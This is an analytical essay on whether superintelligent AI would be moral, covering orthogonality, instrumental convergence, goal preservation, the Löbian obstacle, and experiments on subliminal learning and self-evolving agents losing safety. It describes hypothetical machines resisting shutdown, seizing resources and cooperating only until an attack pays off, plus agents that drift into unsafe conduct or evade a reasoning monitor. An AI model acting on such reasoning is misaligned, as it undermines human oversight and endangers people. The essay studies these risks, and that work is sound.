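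Coherence alone is not enough to make an agent good. Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, defends the view that any agent with a consistent policy for acting is thereby ethical. Allan Gibbard objected that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be perfectly coherent. Petersen calls Korsgaard's view highly controversial and builds a longer argument:

1. To carry out its plans, a machine has to cooperate with its own future versions.
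2. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendants. What connects them is a shared goal.
3. The same connection runs backwards to the people who built the machine. Learning what they wanted is therefore part of learning its own goal, and the machine would realise that they wanted useful paperclips.
4. The builders' goals are connected in turn with those of other people, so the machine would look for a goal that fits with everybody's. Petersen thinks that reasoning of this kind plausibly is ethical reasoning.

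The argument depends on its third step. A daughter can understand exactly why her parents raised her to be a doctor and still become a musician. Petersen could reply that the daughter already had wishes of her own, while the machine would still be working out what it wanted. But the machine might settle on a goal in some other way before it took any interest in its builders' intentions.

Petersen also admits an exception. If somebody specified the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, the machine might have nothing left to learn, and people would be in serious trouble. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent, but his argument combines five claims that he attributes to Bostrom with one of his own. If the six claims were independent and each 82 per cent likely, the chance that all were true would be about 30 per cent.

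### Dietrich's better robots

In his 2011 book chapter *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich agrees with Hall that evolution limits how good people can become. He argues that preferences for relatives, one's own group and mating helped the species survive but also lead to child abuse, racism and rape. He thinks education has limited power to change behavior with such deep evolutionary roots, which machines would not have.

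According to Dietrich, people become moral through what he calls the Copernican turn. They learn that other people have hopes and fears like their own, and conclude that since they matter, others must matter too. Dietrich thinks machines could complete this turn almost instantly. A moral machine would know that slavery was wrong as soon as it considered the idea, while people took thousands of years to see this. He concludes that humanity has a duty to build such machines and then let itself die out.

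Dietrich does not believe intelligence is enough to make a machine moral. He notes that there are plenty of intelligent evil people, and that a moral machine would also need sympathy, which he considers a conscious feeling. His argument therefore depends on whether engineers could build a machine that has sympathy. He thinks they could, because human-level intelligence would bring consciousness "for free", and the Copernican turn would then produce sympathy. His evidence for the first claim is that humans and other animals are conscious, but machines might achieve the same intelligence in a different way. The second claim is close to circular, because Dietrich also says making the turn requires sympathy. He accepts that evolution gave people their moral instincts along with their immoral ones, so a machine with no evolutionary past might begin with neither.

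## Why might intelligence and morality come apart?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) introduced the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. Bostrom claimed that nearly every point on this graph represents a mind that could exist.

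Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A navigation program has a little of this skill. It finds the fastest route equally well for a driver visiting a sick friend and for one going to rob a bank, and improving its route-finding would not make it treat them differently. Bostrom thought a machine far more capable than people could also lack moral concern. One of his examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi.

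A few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a machine that strongly wanted to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis false if taken literally and defends a restricted version that leaves out goals too complex for an agent to work with and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Neither restriction excludes a goal for being immoral or pointless.

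### Can reason choose a final goal?

The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. The belief that it is raining makes you take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine with no desire to do right could learn everything about right and wrong and still not act on that knowledge.

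Bostrom argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate people by themselves. A machine might have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might also work so differently from a human mind that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish being intelligent from being reasonable. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except for what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but pointed out that the man could still be an excellent planner. For example, he might be very clever at getting his dentist to move every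 appointment to a Tuesday.

Whether the thesis holds therefore depends largely on how we define intelligence. If intelligence includes being sensible about what to want, the man with the strange attitude to Tuesdays lacks some of it, and the thesis is in doubt. Bostrom preferred the narrower meaning, which leaves this out, because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do. That seems the right choice for thinking about danger, since proving that a machine's goal was irrational would not stop the machine from pursuing it.

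### Anthropomorphism and the burden of proof

In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) dispute the idea that more intelligent machines will be more moral. They call the supposed connection "sheer anthropomorphism", meaning that it projects human traits onto machines. They add that it fails even for humans, since it is easy to find clever people who are immoral and unintelligent people who are thoroughly decent. Armstrong gives examples from science, including the humanitarian Charles Darwin, the vindictive Isaac Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners.

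These cases show that intelligence does not guarantee morality, but not that the two are unrelated, just as a few clumsy tall people don't show that height is useless in basketball. The charge of anthropomorphism is fair against someone who simply imagines a superintelligence as a wise old man. It doesn't apply to Petersen, whose argument begins with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, or to philosophers who think morality follows from reason in any being.

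*General purpose intelligence*, an earlier online version of Armstrong's paper, opens with the hope that it will force people who assume a smart enough machine would find the right morality to defend that view. Armstrong points out how much that view rules out. If no capable machine could have the final goal of calculating pi, then neither training nor evolution could produce one. A human society that spent a million years and vast resources trying to build one would also fail, even if some powerful being had promised to destroy everyone unless they succeeded, and had promised never to switch the machine on.

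Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary, and they are very hard to believe for a goal as simple as calculating pi. He also says that a society determined to pursue the goal itself would have to be unable to do so, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. This example proves less, because people who calculated pi to escape destruction would value it only as a means to survive. They would show that intelligent beings can pursue a pointless goal very effectively, but not that any of them could value it for its own sake.

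### Possible, likely, or a product of training?

People often run three claims together when they discuss orthogonality:

1. Highly intelligent machines with immoral or pointless goals are possible.
2. Such machines are likely.
3. Present training methods produce them.

Logic can settle whether intelligence without morality is possible, but not how likely it is. The French novelist Georges Perec wrote a novel without the letter *e*, so such novels are possible, but you can infer almost nothing from this about the next novel you pick up. To estimate how likely it is to lack an *e*, you would need to know how novelists write.

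Bostrom was clear that his thesis concerned logical possibility. He made a separate claim about engineering, that a machine that cared only about pi would probably be easier to build than one that cared about human welfare. This claim was reasonable when people imagined programmers writing a machine's goal by hand, because a programmer can define the digits of pi in a few lines and nobody can do that for human welfare. It is less obvious for language models, which developers train on human writing and human feedback. It might be quite difficult to give such a model a lasting desire for nothing but pi, though it might also be difficult to give it real concern for people, since a model can learn to write about kindness without being kind.

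Developers do not pick a machine's goals at random, so counting possible goals does not show how a machine would behave, even though most are worthless by human standards and a random one would almost certainly be bad. Armstrong expects developers to aim for a narrow set of goals, and he treats the thesis mainly as a warning to them that intelligence will not correct a bad aim. They could also give a machine exactly the goal they intended and discover afterwards that it was not what they wanted.

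*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then reason as if they had shown what is likely, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair when the thesis is the only evidence offered. But the possibility alone refutes the argument that a superintelligence must be good because it is intelligent. Experiments on real systems are needed to find out how often training goes wrong.

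### Why indifference would be dangerous

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why even a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi might be harmful. Agents with very different final goals often have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, much as someone who wants to build a hospital and someone who wants to buy a yacht both need money. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier described such tendencies as the "basic drives" of advanced AI.

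The pi machine would have several of these intermediate goals:

- It cannot calculate anything after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it has no fear of death.
- More computers and more electricity mean more digits, so it has a reason to acquire them.
- Better algorithms and hardware also mean more digits, so it has a reason to improve itself and its technology.

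A modest goal would not always remove the danger. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the machine would continue as long as checking had no downside and no other action served its goal better.

People use land, energy and materials that such a machine could use, and they might try to switch it off. Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe the same conflict with a machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. They quote Yudkowsky's remark that such an AI would neither love nor hate you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". A machine could destroy people without cruelty, as road builders destroy an anthill, although Hall's phrase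 "superhuman psychopath" may suggest otherwise.

The same machine might behave very well while it was weak. Suppose it expects to calculate 100 trillion digits if it cooperates with people, 1,000 trillion if it seizes their computers, and none if it tries and fails. With a 5 per cent chance of success, an attempt would yield 50 trillion digits on average, so the machine would do better to cooperate. With a 20 per cent chance, the average would be 200 trillion, and the machine would attack. Its goal and its knowledge of ethics would be the same in both cases. Bostrom warned that a machine which helped people only because this served its goal would "instantly take a sinister turn" once harming them served it better. This is a serious problem for Hall's hope that machines would be honest because honesty benefits them.

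Instrumental convergence also has limits. Bostrom claims that the same instrumental reasons arise for a wide range of goals and situations, but not for all of them. An agent that can't easily gather more resources may find them not worth the effort. Agents that face rivals of similar power have to consider how those rivals will respond, and Bostrom admitted that nobody fully understood how this would change their behavior. The thesis is most worrying for a single machine that is far ahead of everyone else, which a hard takeoff might produce.

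### A machine that knows every ethical theory

Suppose the pi machine has read all of moral philosophy. It can explain Hume, Kant and Singer better than any professor and predict what each would say about a new case. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) deny that a machine could easily be both this broadly intelligent and permanently devoted to one pointless goal. Others think such a machine could not be fully rational, or that it could exist but would be rare.

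| View | Could this machine exist? | What would its knowledge of ethics do? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humean | Yes | Help it to predict and persuade people, without changing its goal |
| Kantian | Not as a fully rational agent | Show it that its conduct was unreasonable, so that it changed |
| Müller and Cannon | Only if its intelligence is narrow | Let it ask whether pi is worth pursuing, and perhaps give it up |
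| Realist who doubts the likelihood | Yes, but rarely | Move most machines of this kind towards doing right |

### Kant's alternative

Chalmers contrasted Hume's view with that of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Kant's best-known test is to ask whether you could want everybody to act on the same rule as you. If you borrow money by falsely promising to repay it, you cannot want everyone to do the same, because nobody would then believe such promises and you would get no loan.

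The pi machine's rule might be to take whatever it needs from anyone too weak to resist. It could not want a stronger machine to follow that rule, since the stronger machine might take its computers. A Kantian would say that the pi machine is making an exception for itself without a reason. A Humean would reply that it never wanted everyone to follow its rule. It wants digits, and it can admit that it would hate to be treated that way but still see no reason to stop.

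The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to close this gap in *Reason and Morality* (1978), which Armstrong cites as a source for later arguments that AIs would behave morally. Gewirth argued that agents need freedom and well-being to act, so each must claim a right to them. Each claims this right simply because it is an agent, so to be consistent it must grant the same right to every other agent. The argument is weakest at the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. The pi machine needs electricity, but it can stop people from cutting off the supply without thinking that they would wrong it by doing so.

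If Kant was right, and if more intelligent systems are also more rational, Chalmers thought that an intelligence explosion could bring a "morality explosion" with it. But he listed several ways this could fail. A system might become more intelligent without becoming more rational. Kant's idea of rationality might already include morality, so being good at science or planning would not make a machine rational in his sense. Intelligence could also affect a machine's values without making them more moral. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He also noted that if Kant was right, a machine's reasoning could overturn the good values its builders had chosen.

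### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept that, under suitable definitions, superintelligence could escape human control and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But they object to combining these claims. The claim about control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have but greater, while the claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a goal that somebody has already set. An argument that relies on both claims therefore changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through, so its conclusion doesn't follow.

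They then look for one meaning of "intelligence" that works throughout. If intelligence is general, the problem is that people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing, and a machine that surpassed people in almost every field should be able to do the same. If intelligence is only instrumental, it is hard to see where the danger comes from, since a chess program can beat every human player without any information about the world beyond the board.

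To become dangerous, a Go-playing superintelligence would have to notice that it needs electricity and that people control the supply. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside the frame. They find it arbitrary to suppose that such a program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but could not think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the machine could consider both thoughts but would accept only the first. He compares the second to the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, which intelligent beings can consider but reject because it is false. If "more important" means more important to the machine, then nothing is more important than winning, so the second thought is also false.

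Häggström also asks how the machine would decide that another goal was better. It would need a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is its present goal. If you urged the pi machine to protect forests instead, it would choose whichever option led to more digits. If it switched because forests were worthier, then pi had never been its only final goal. Petersen tried to escape much the same dilemma with his idea of coherence. Häggström concedes that his own reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he set out to defend.

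Müller and Cannon are right that a machine would need to understand the world broadly to threaten it. But it could understand another goal without adopting it, just as a devoted chess player can understand why someone else would rather go fishing. Their own analogy supports this. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to an army general who may decide to lose a battle. The general understands far more than the soldier and changes plans freely, but always to win the war.

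Müller and Cannon's argument does show that defenders of orthogonality need a further premise to explain why a machine that can reflect on its goal would not be moved by what it found. Hume's theory or the view that no goal is better than any other would supply that premise, but both are controversial. Müller and Cannon still expect that highly capable instrumental systems could do great damage if people designed or used them badly.

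### Accepting the possibility and denying the likelihood

A moral realist, who believes in objective moral truths, can agree that the pi machine is possible and still expect most superintelligences to be good. The realist might say that a mind that understands everything except why cruelty matters is possible but unusual, like a person born unable to feel pain, and that it would be a mistake to plan around such exceptions.

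The online essay *The Domain of Orthogonality* goes further, arguing that if moral truths motivate by themselves, a large part of Bostrom's graph would be empty. Bostrom's answer was that a machine could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths fully, much as a colour-blind physicist can master the theory of light. This keeps the pi machine possible, but it leaves open whether machines that learn about the world in general would usually acquire the missing faculty, and the realist's estimate depends on that.

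The realist can also doubt that real machines would have the kind of goal Bostrom described. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a blog post about his book, observes that Bostrom's replies to critics rely on overwhelming and stable final goals, and that he claims only that a machine could be programmed to have them. Chalmers similarly thought it unclear whether all AIs, or even people, keep their goals separate from their reasoning. A machine with many competing goals could reflect on each one by judging it against the others. It might then change its mind as people do, though people who reflect do not always become morally better.

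Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal changing as the machine reflects, and asks where it could settle. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if every intelligent being must discover and obey one true morality. Between these extremes, there might be a handful of stable goals, some good for people and some terrible. Developers would then not have to specify a perfect goal, but they would have to start the machine with one that reflection would turn into a good one.

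The possibility that superintelligence brings morality reduces the danger without removing it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it does, and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 14 per cent, if moral machines are safe. Häggström points out that they might not be. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently, so a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace everyone with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom suggested a compromise in case people could choose the machine's values, which would use almost the whole accessible universe for pleasure but set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals.

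## Would a machine that rewrites itself keep the values it began with?

Even if engineers gave a machine a conscience, the machine would have to keep it through every rewrite. Some writers expect capable machines to protect their goals. Others expect value drift, in which goals change across rounds of self-modification or from one system to the next. Both could be right, because a machine might try to protect its goals and fail.

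### The argument that machines would guard their goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from change, because a machine judges any proposed rewrite by the goals it has now. A machine that cares only about calculating pi, for example, would reject a rewrite that made it care about prime numbers instead. The new version would be content with primes, but the present version makes the decision and values only digits of pi. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a book-loving machine that acquires the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion and would then work against everything it had wanted. He expected machines to study themselves in detail and make their goals explicit before changing their own code.

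The same reasoning would protect a machine's moral values only if they were part of its final goal. If that goal were to treat people fairly, the machine could predict that deleting it would lead to less fairness, so it would keep the goal. But if the machine had a different goal and a rule against lying got in the way, it would have a reason to remove the rule. Omohundro thought a machine would treat any barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do what it could not do itself.

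He also described three exceptions. A machine might have a strange goal that refers to its own stored goals, or it might run short of memory and delete the parts of its goals that it never expected to use. He thought neither was likely to matter much. The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is more troubling. A machine in a conflict could deliberately change its values for the worse by giving itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would harm the machine itself. It could then show its rivals the change so that they would leave it alone.

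Omohundro's argument applies to a machine that has definite goals and can foresee how a rewrite would affect them. This describes today's language models poorly, because nobody can find a written goal among a model's weights, and its developers decide how to retrain it.

### Hall's invariants

Hall asked how anyone could know that machines would keep their good qualities after improving themselves "beyond recognition". He borrowed from mathematics the idea of an invariant, a property that stays the same while the thing itself changes. For example, cutting up a paper square and rearranging the pieces changes its shape but not its area. Hall advised builders to start with desirable traits that no self-improving machine would want to discard.

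| Hall's invariant | Why a machine would keep it | Would a psychopath keep it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of economics and game theory | It helps in dealing with others | Yes |
| Intelligence | It helps with almost any goal | Yes |
| Ability to guarantee its own trustworthiness | Others will cooperate with it | Yes, while it needs partners |
| Lack of violent emotions | Rage leads to bad decisions | Yes |
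| Enlightened self-interest | Evolution favors it | Yes |

Trustworthiness is the only trait on the list that comes close to being moral, and it is not enough, since two machines could keep every promise to each other while robbing a third. The list does not include concern for others. Hall also counted self-interest as bad news, but he thought it could be stabilising because a community can reward and punish a self-interested machine. This works only if the community is strong enough to punish the machine.

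Shulman's exception is a problem for the item about emotions, because a desire for revenge can be useful as a threat. Hall replied that nobody would believe such a threat from a machine that could edit out its anger before acting on it. But a machine could edit out its honesty in the same way, and Hall's solution for honesty was to let others inspect the program. If inspection can make a promise believable, it can also make a threat believable. Hall gave a better answer elsewhere in the chapter, where he argued that a police force makes private revenge unnecessary. This is plausible as long as no machine is stronger than the police.

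Hall's invariants would probably survive because they are useful, but for the same reason they are little evidence that a machine is good. Omohundro's argument gives more hope that a machine would stay kind, because one that cared about people for their own sake would have a reason to keep caring even when it gained nothing.

### The Löbian obstacle

To keep its goals, a machine must be able to determine whether its successor will share them. It could require a proof, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does before any rewrite. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that trusting a successor in this setting means formally proving that its conclusions will be true. Yudkowsky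 and Herreshoff found that the most straightforward design runs into a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose a parent machine acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

1. The parent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It cannot check every action in advance, because the successor will think of actions that the parent has not.
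3. It does know that the successor will act only after proving in T that the action is safe.
4. To conclude that the action really is safe, the parent needs a general principle that whatever T proves is true.
5. T cannot supply that principle. The logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T can prove anyway.

If T contained the general principle, the principle would apply to false statements too, so T would prove "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 1 = 2, which would make it useless for checking safety. The parent could avoid this by building a successor that uses a weaker system, since a stronger system can prove a suitable weaker one reliable. But each generation would then have to reason with a weaker system than the last, even though the machines are supposed to be improving.

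The obstacle concerns agents that insist on proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with pointing out that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, which could be 99.9 per cent confident in a successor without proving anything. Armstrong had not shown that these agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including some that follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps to the plan it would have chosen before learning its present circumstances. These results suggest that stable values are possible in principle, but they do not provide a way to check a language model, and the values that stay stable could be bad ones.

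A machine's doubts about its successors could also slow a takeoff. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, argues that a machine with many copies would usually still want to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies' commitment. A machine that doubts its copies should have more doubts about a successor with a new design. It might decline to build one for much the same reason people worry about building the machine, although a machine racing against rivals might take the risk.

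### Small errors over many generations

Small errors in alignment (making a system's goals match what its developers want) could compound as a machine repeatedly rewrites itself. Clark calculates that an alignment method that is 99.9 per cent accurate would be about 95 per cent accurate after 50 generations and about 61 per cent accurate after 500. Fifty generations would take half a century if each lasted a year, but less than a year if each lasted a week, so a hard takeoff could leave people little time to notice the errors.

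Clark's calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way. Suppose each new model adds one point of error, and testers then remove half of the total. The error left after testing is half a point for the first model and three-quarters for the second, and it never exceeds one. The error stays bounded only if testers compare each model with the original standard. If they check only that it resembles the previous model, every model could pass while the series drifted far from the original.

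It also matters whether the errors point in the same direction. A hundred equal errors in random directions partly cancel out and typically leave a system about ten times as far from its starting point as one error would. If they all point the same way, the system ends up a hundred times as far. Experiments can help show whether training pushes models in a consistent direction, and whether people would notice.

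### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, a method called distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely repeated:

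1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train the student on the rest, without showing it the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes picked cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in models whose weights are public. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. A system that trained on its own outputs would meet that condition, while a successor built from scratch might not.

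More serious traits can pass the same way. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent by limiting how far training could move the student towards the trait. That defence works only if the developer knows which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) identifies the same weakness in earlier defences. Removing suspicious data may not work either, because the numbers look harmless.

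Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, 8.9 per cent of the Qwen model's answers mentioned wolves. After training, the figure was 50.4 per cent when the researchers used Qwen's default standing instructions in both training and testing, but only 12.9 per cent when they left the instructions out of the test. With standing instructions that called the model ChatGPT, the figures were 97.9 and 13 per cent. The effect also depended on LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. It was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

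Hidden signals in numbers are therefore unlikely to cause steady drift from one generation to the next. This does not rule them out for OpenAI's models, where the effect was more reliable, because OpenAI does not say how its training service works. A model's ordinary writing could also pass on its habits without any hidden signal.

### Agents that become less careful as they learn

Drift can also happen inside a single agent as it learns from its own work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that updated their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). In one experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it those strategies and asked it for harmful code. In another experiment, software searched for a workflow that solved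 more programming problems.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, studied changes to the weights. They took three small models, with roughly one to four billion weights each, and ran 500 steps of training on problems that the models had generated themselves. All three kinds of change made the systems less likely to refuse harmful requests:

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
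| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Weights | 96–99% | 70–75% |

These changes did not all have the same cause. The coding agent's weights stayed the same, so the model presumably still knew whatever it had known about harmful code, but its notes on getting tasks done had changed its behaviour. Telling it to treat the notes only as references raised its refusal rate to 66.9 per cent, still well below the original level. The evolved workflow made three attempts at each task and tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one.

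Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and found that the agent's behavior was stable for the first 50. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The agents also handled tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of test cases on average. The researchers did not compare this with the agents' earlier behavior, so it is better evidence of careless programming than of drift.

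In the three small models, refusals fell mostly within the first 200 steps and then levelled off. This is less alarming than Clark's compounding errors. Liu, Fu and Ho propose finding the internal features that produce refusals, which are less than 2 per cent of a model's features, and holding them almost fixed while the rest change. They report that this preserves safety with little loss of ability. The result would be an artificial version of Hall's invariants, although it protects only a habit of refusing, which is a small part of a conscience.

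Later studies looked at whether agents carry unsafe behavior into new tasks. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving experience as reusable skills. After completing unsafe tasks, all 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 then caused harm in a new session without any harmful instruction. A mitigation reduced this harm by 16 percentage points with little loss of usefulness.

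In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave agents the simulated files of a fictional person and asked for ordinary help with things like appointments and finances, without any malicious instructions. Some agents could revise their own instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback, while otherwise identical agents could not. The self-revising agents completed 47.2 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the others, but they broke safety rules in 43.9 per cent of tests, while the fixed agents never did. One self-revising agent wrote a tool that hid personal details only on request, instead of by default.

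The contrast between 43.9 per cent and zero exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched automatically for tasks that the fixed agents would pass and the self-revising agents would fail. Across all the task versions the search tried, the self-revising agents failed 32 per cent of the time and the fixed agents 24 per cent. This smaller gap is still clear evidence that self-revision made the agents less safe, at least on tasks chosen to expose the problem. A monitor that read one model's written reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worse when the fault was inside a tool, because the reasoning could then look harmless.

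### From the laboratory to a takeoff

These experiments concern methods that people already use. Agents that keep notes and reusable skills are already popular, and developers commonly train one model on another's output. But the researchers let changes accumulate in simulated settings, without the repeated checks a careful company could make. A company can test a new model before releasing it, and a user can delete an agent's memory. None of the experiments followed a long series of models, each building the next, so they cannot show whether drift would level off or compound over dozens of generations.

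They also measured moral conduct, mostly by counting refusals and broken rules. No agent decided that it would be better off without moral values. The agents saved whatever seemed to help with the task, apparently without checking how it would affect their values. Omohundro's argument is about machines that examine a rewrite before accepting it, so these results don't test it.

A machine's values might therefore drift at first and stabilize later. Early systems could drift because they cannot foresee the effects of their own updates. Later ones could become capable enough to protect whatever goals they had by then, including any errors that drift had introduced. People would have to find and correct those errors before that point, and in a hard takeoff they might have only weeks.

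## What do people and current AI systems show about intelligence and morality?

Researchers can check some of the theory against people and machines that already exist. Studies of people mostly measure conduct, such as crimes or choices in a game. Studies of AI models started with moral judgement, which is easier to test, and moved on to conduct as models began to act on their own.

### Does crime fall with intelligence?

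Hall wrote that crime is "strongly and negatively correlated with IQ". He said that almost all career criminals are poor and of lesser intelligence, unlike the suave jewel thief in films.

The correlation exists, but "strongly" is an exaggeration. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, linked the intelligence test scores of 700,514 Swedish men, tested for military service at about age 18, to court records up to 2009. Among the men they compared with brothers, those convicted of violence scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower than the rest, or roughly ten IQ points. With a gap of that size, about a quarter of the convicted men would still outscore the average man with no conviction.

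A low score and a conviction could also have a common cause, such as a harsh childhood. Allowing for family income, a single mother and the size of the town made almost no difference. Frisell and colleagues then compared brothers, who share much more than that:

| Who is compared | Change per point on a nine-point ability scale |
| --- | --- |
| Men from different families | −0.19 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 |
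| Half-brothers raised together | −0.13 |
| Full brothers | −0.10 |

The further the figure is below zero, the more steeply the risk of a conviction falls as ability rises. For example, if a man of average ability has a 5.5 per cent risk, a man 15 IQ points below average would have a risk of about 11 per cent with a figure of −0.19, and about 8 per cent with −0.10.

The link shrinks by nearly half when brothers are compared, but some of that drop comes from errors in the test rather than from family background. Brothers tend to have similar scores, so chance errors make up more of the difference between them. Frisell and colleagues calculated that a test of ordinary reliability would give between −0.14 and −0.17 for full brothers even if family background played no part. The −0.10 they found is about 60 to 70 per cent of that, so family background does not explain most of the link.

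Even among brothers, the link between lower intelligence and crime may not be an effect of intelligence. Comparing brothers cannot separate intelligence from traits that run in families to a similar degree, such as impulsiveness. Frisell and colleagues also suspect that less intelligent offenders are easier to catch and do worse under interrogation, which would make the link look stronger in court records than it is.

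*Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) provides some support for that suspicion. Oleson and Chappell asked 465 people with very high IQs and 756 others about eight offences, including robbery, kidnapping and homicide. The high-IQ group reported more offending and more arrests, but fewer convictions. However, the sample was far from representative. Oleson explains in *High-IQ Crime* that the high-IQ group came from a society for people with exceptional scores, elite universities and prisons. The comparison group had an average IQ of 115, so the study provides little evidence about people of ordinary ability. One of the imprisoned respondents, a former management consultant, did what he called a feasibility study before robbing his first bank. He used the skills of his old job for a new purpose, which is consistent with the orthogonality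 thesis.

Two studies with larger samples support the Swedish result. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) found that among Finnish men born in 1987, offending fell fairly steadily as ability rose, with some sign of a different pattern at the very bottom and very top. Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* (2025) describes a study of nearly 500,000 Swedish men in which higher ability was associated with a lower risk of conviction, including among men with a convicted parent. Many of these men were probably also in Frisell's sample, so this study is not a fully independent check.

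Hall was therefore right about the direction of the link, and intelligence may well be one of its causes. But the evidence is about how people act, not why, and the acts in question often harm the person who commits them. An intelligent man may avoid violence because he has a good job to lose and can foresee going to prison. This fits Hall's view that honesty is in a person's own interest, but it does not show that the man cares more about his neighbours than a less intelligent man does.

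### Do intelligent people cooperate more?

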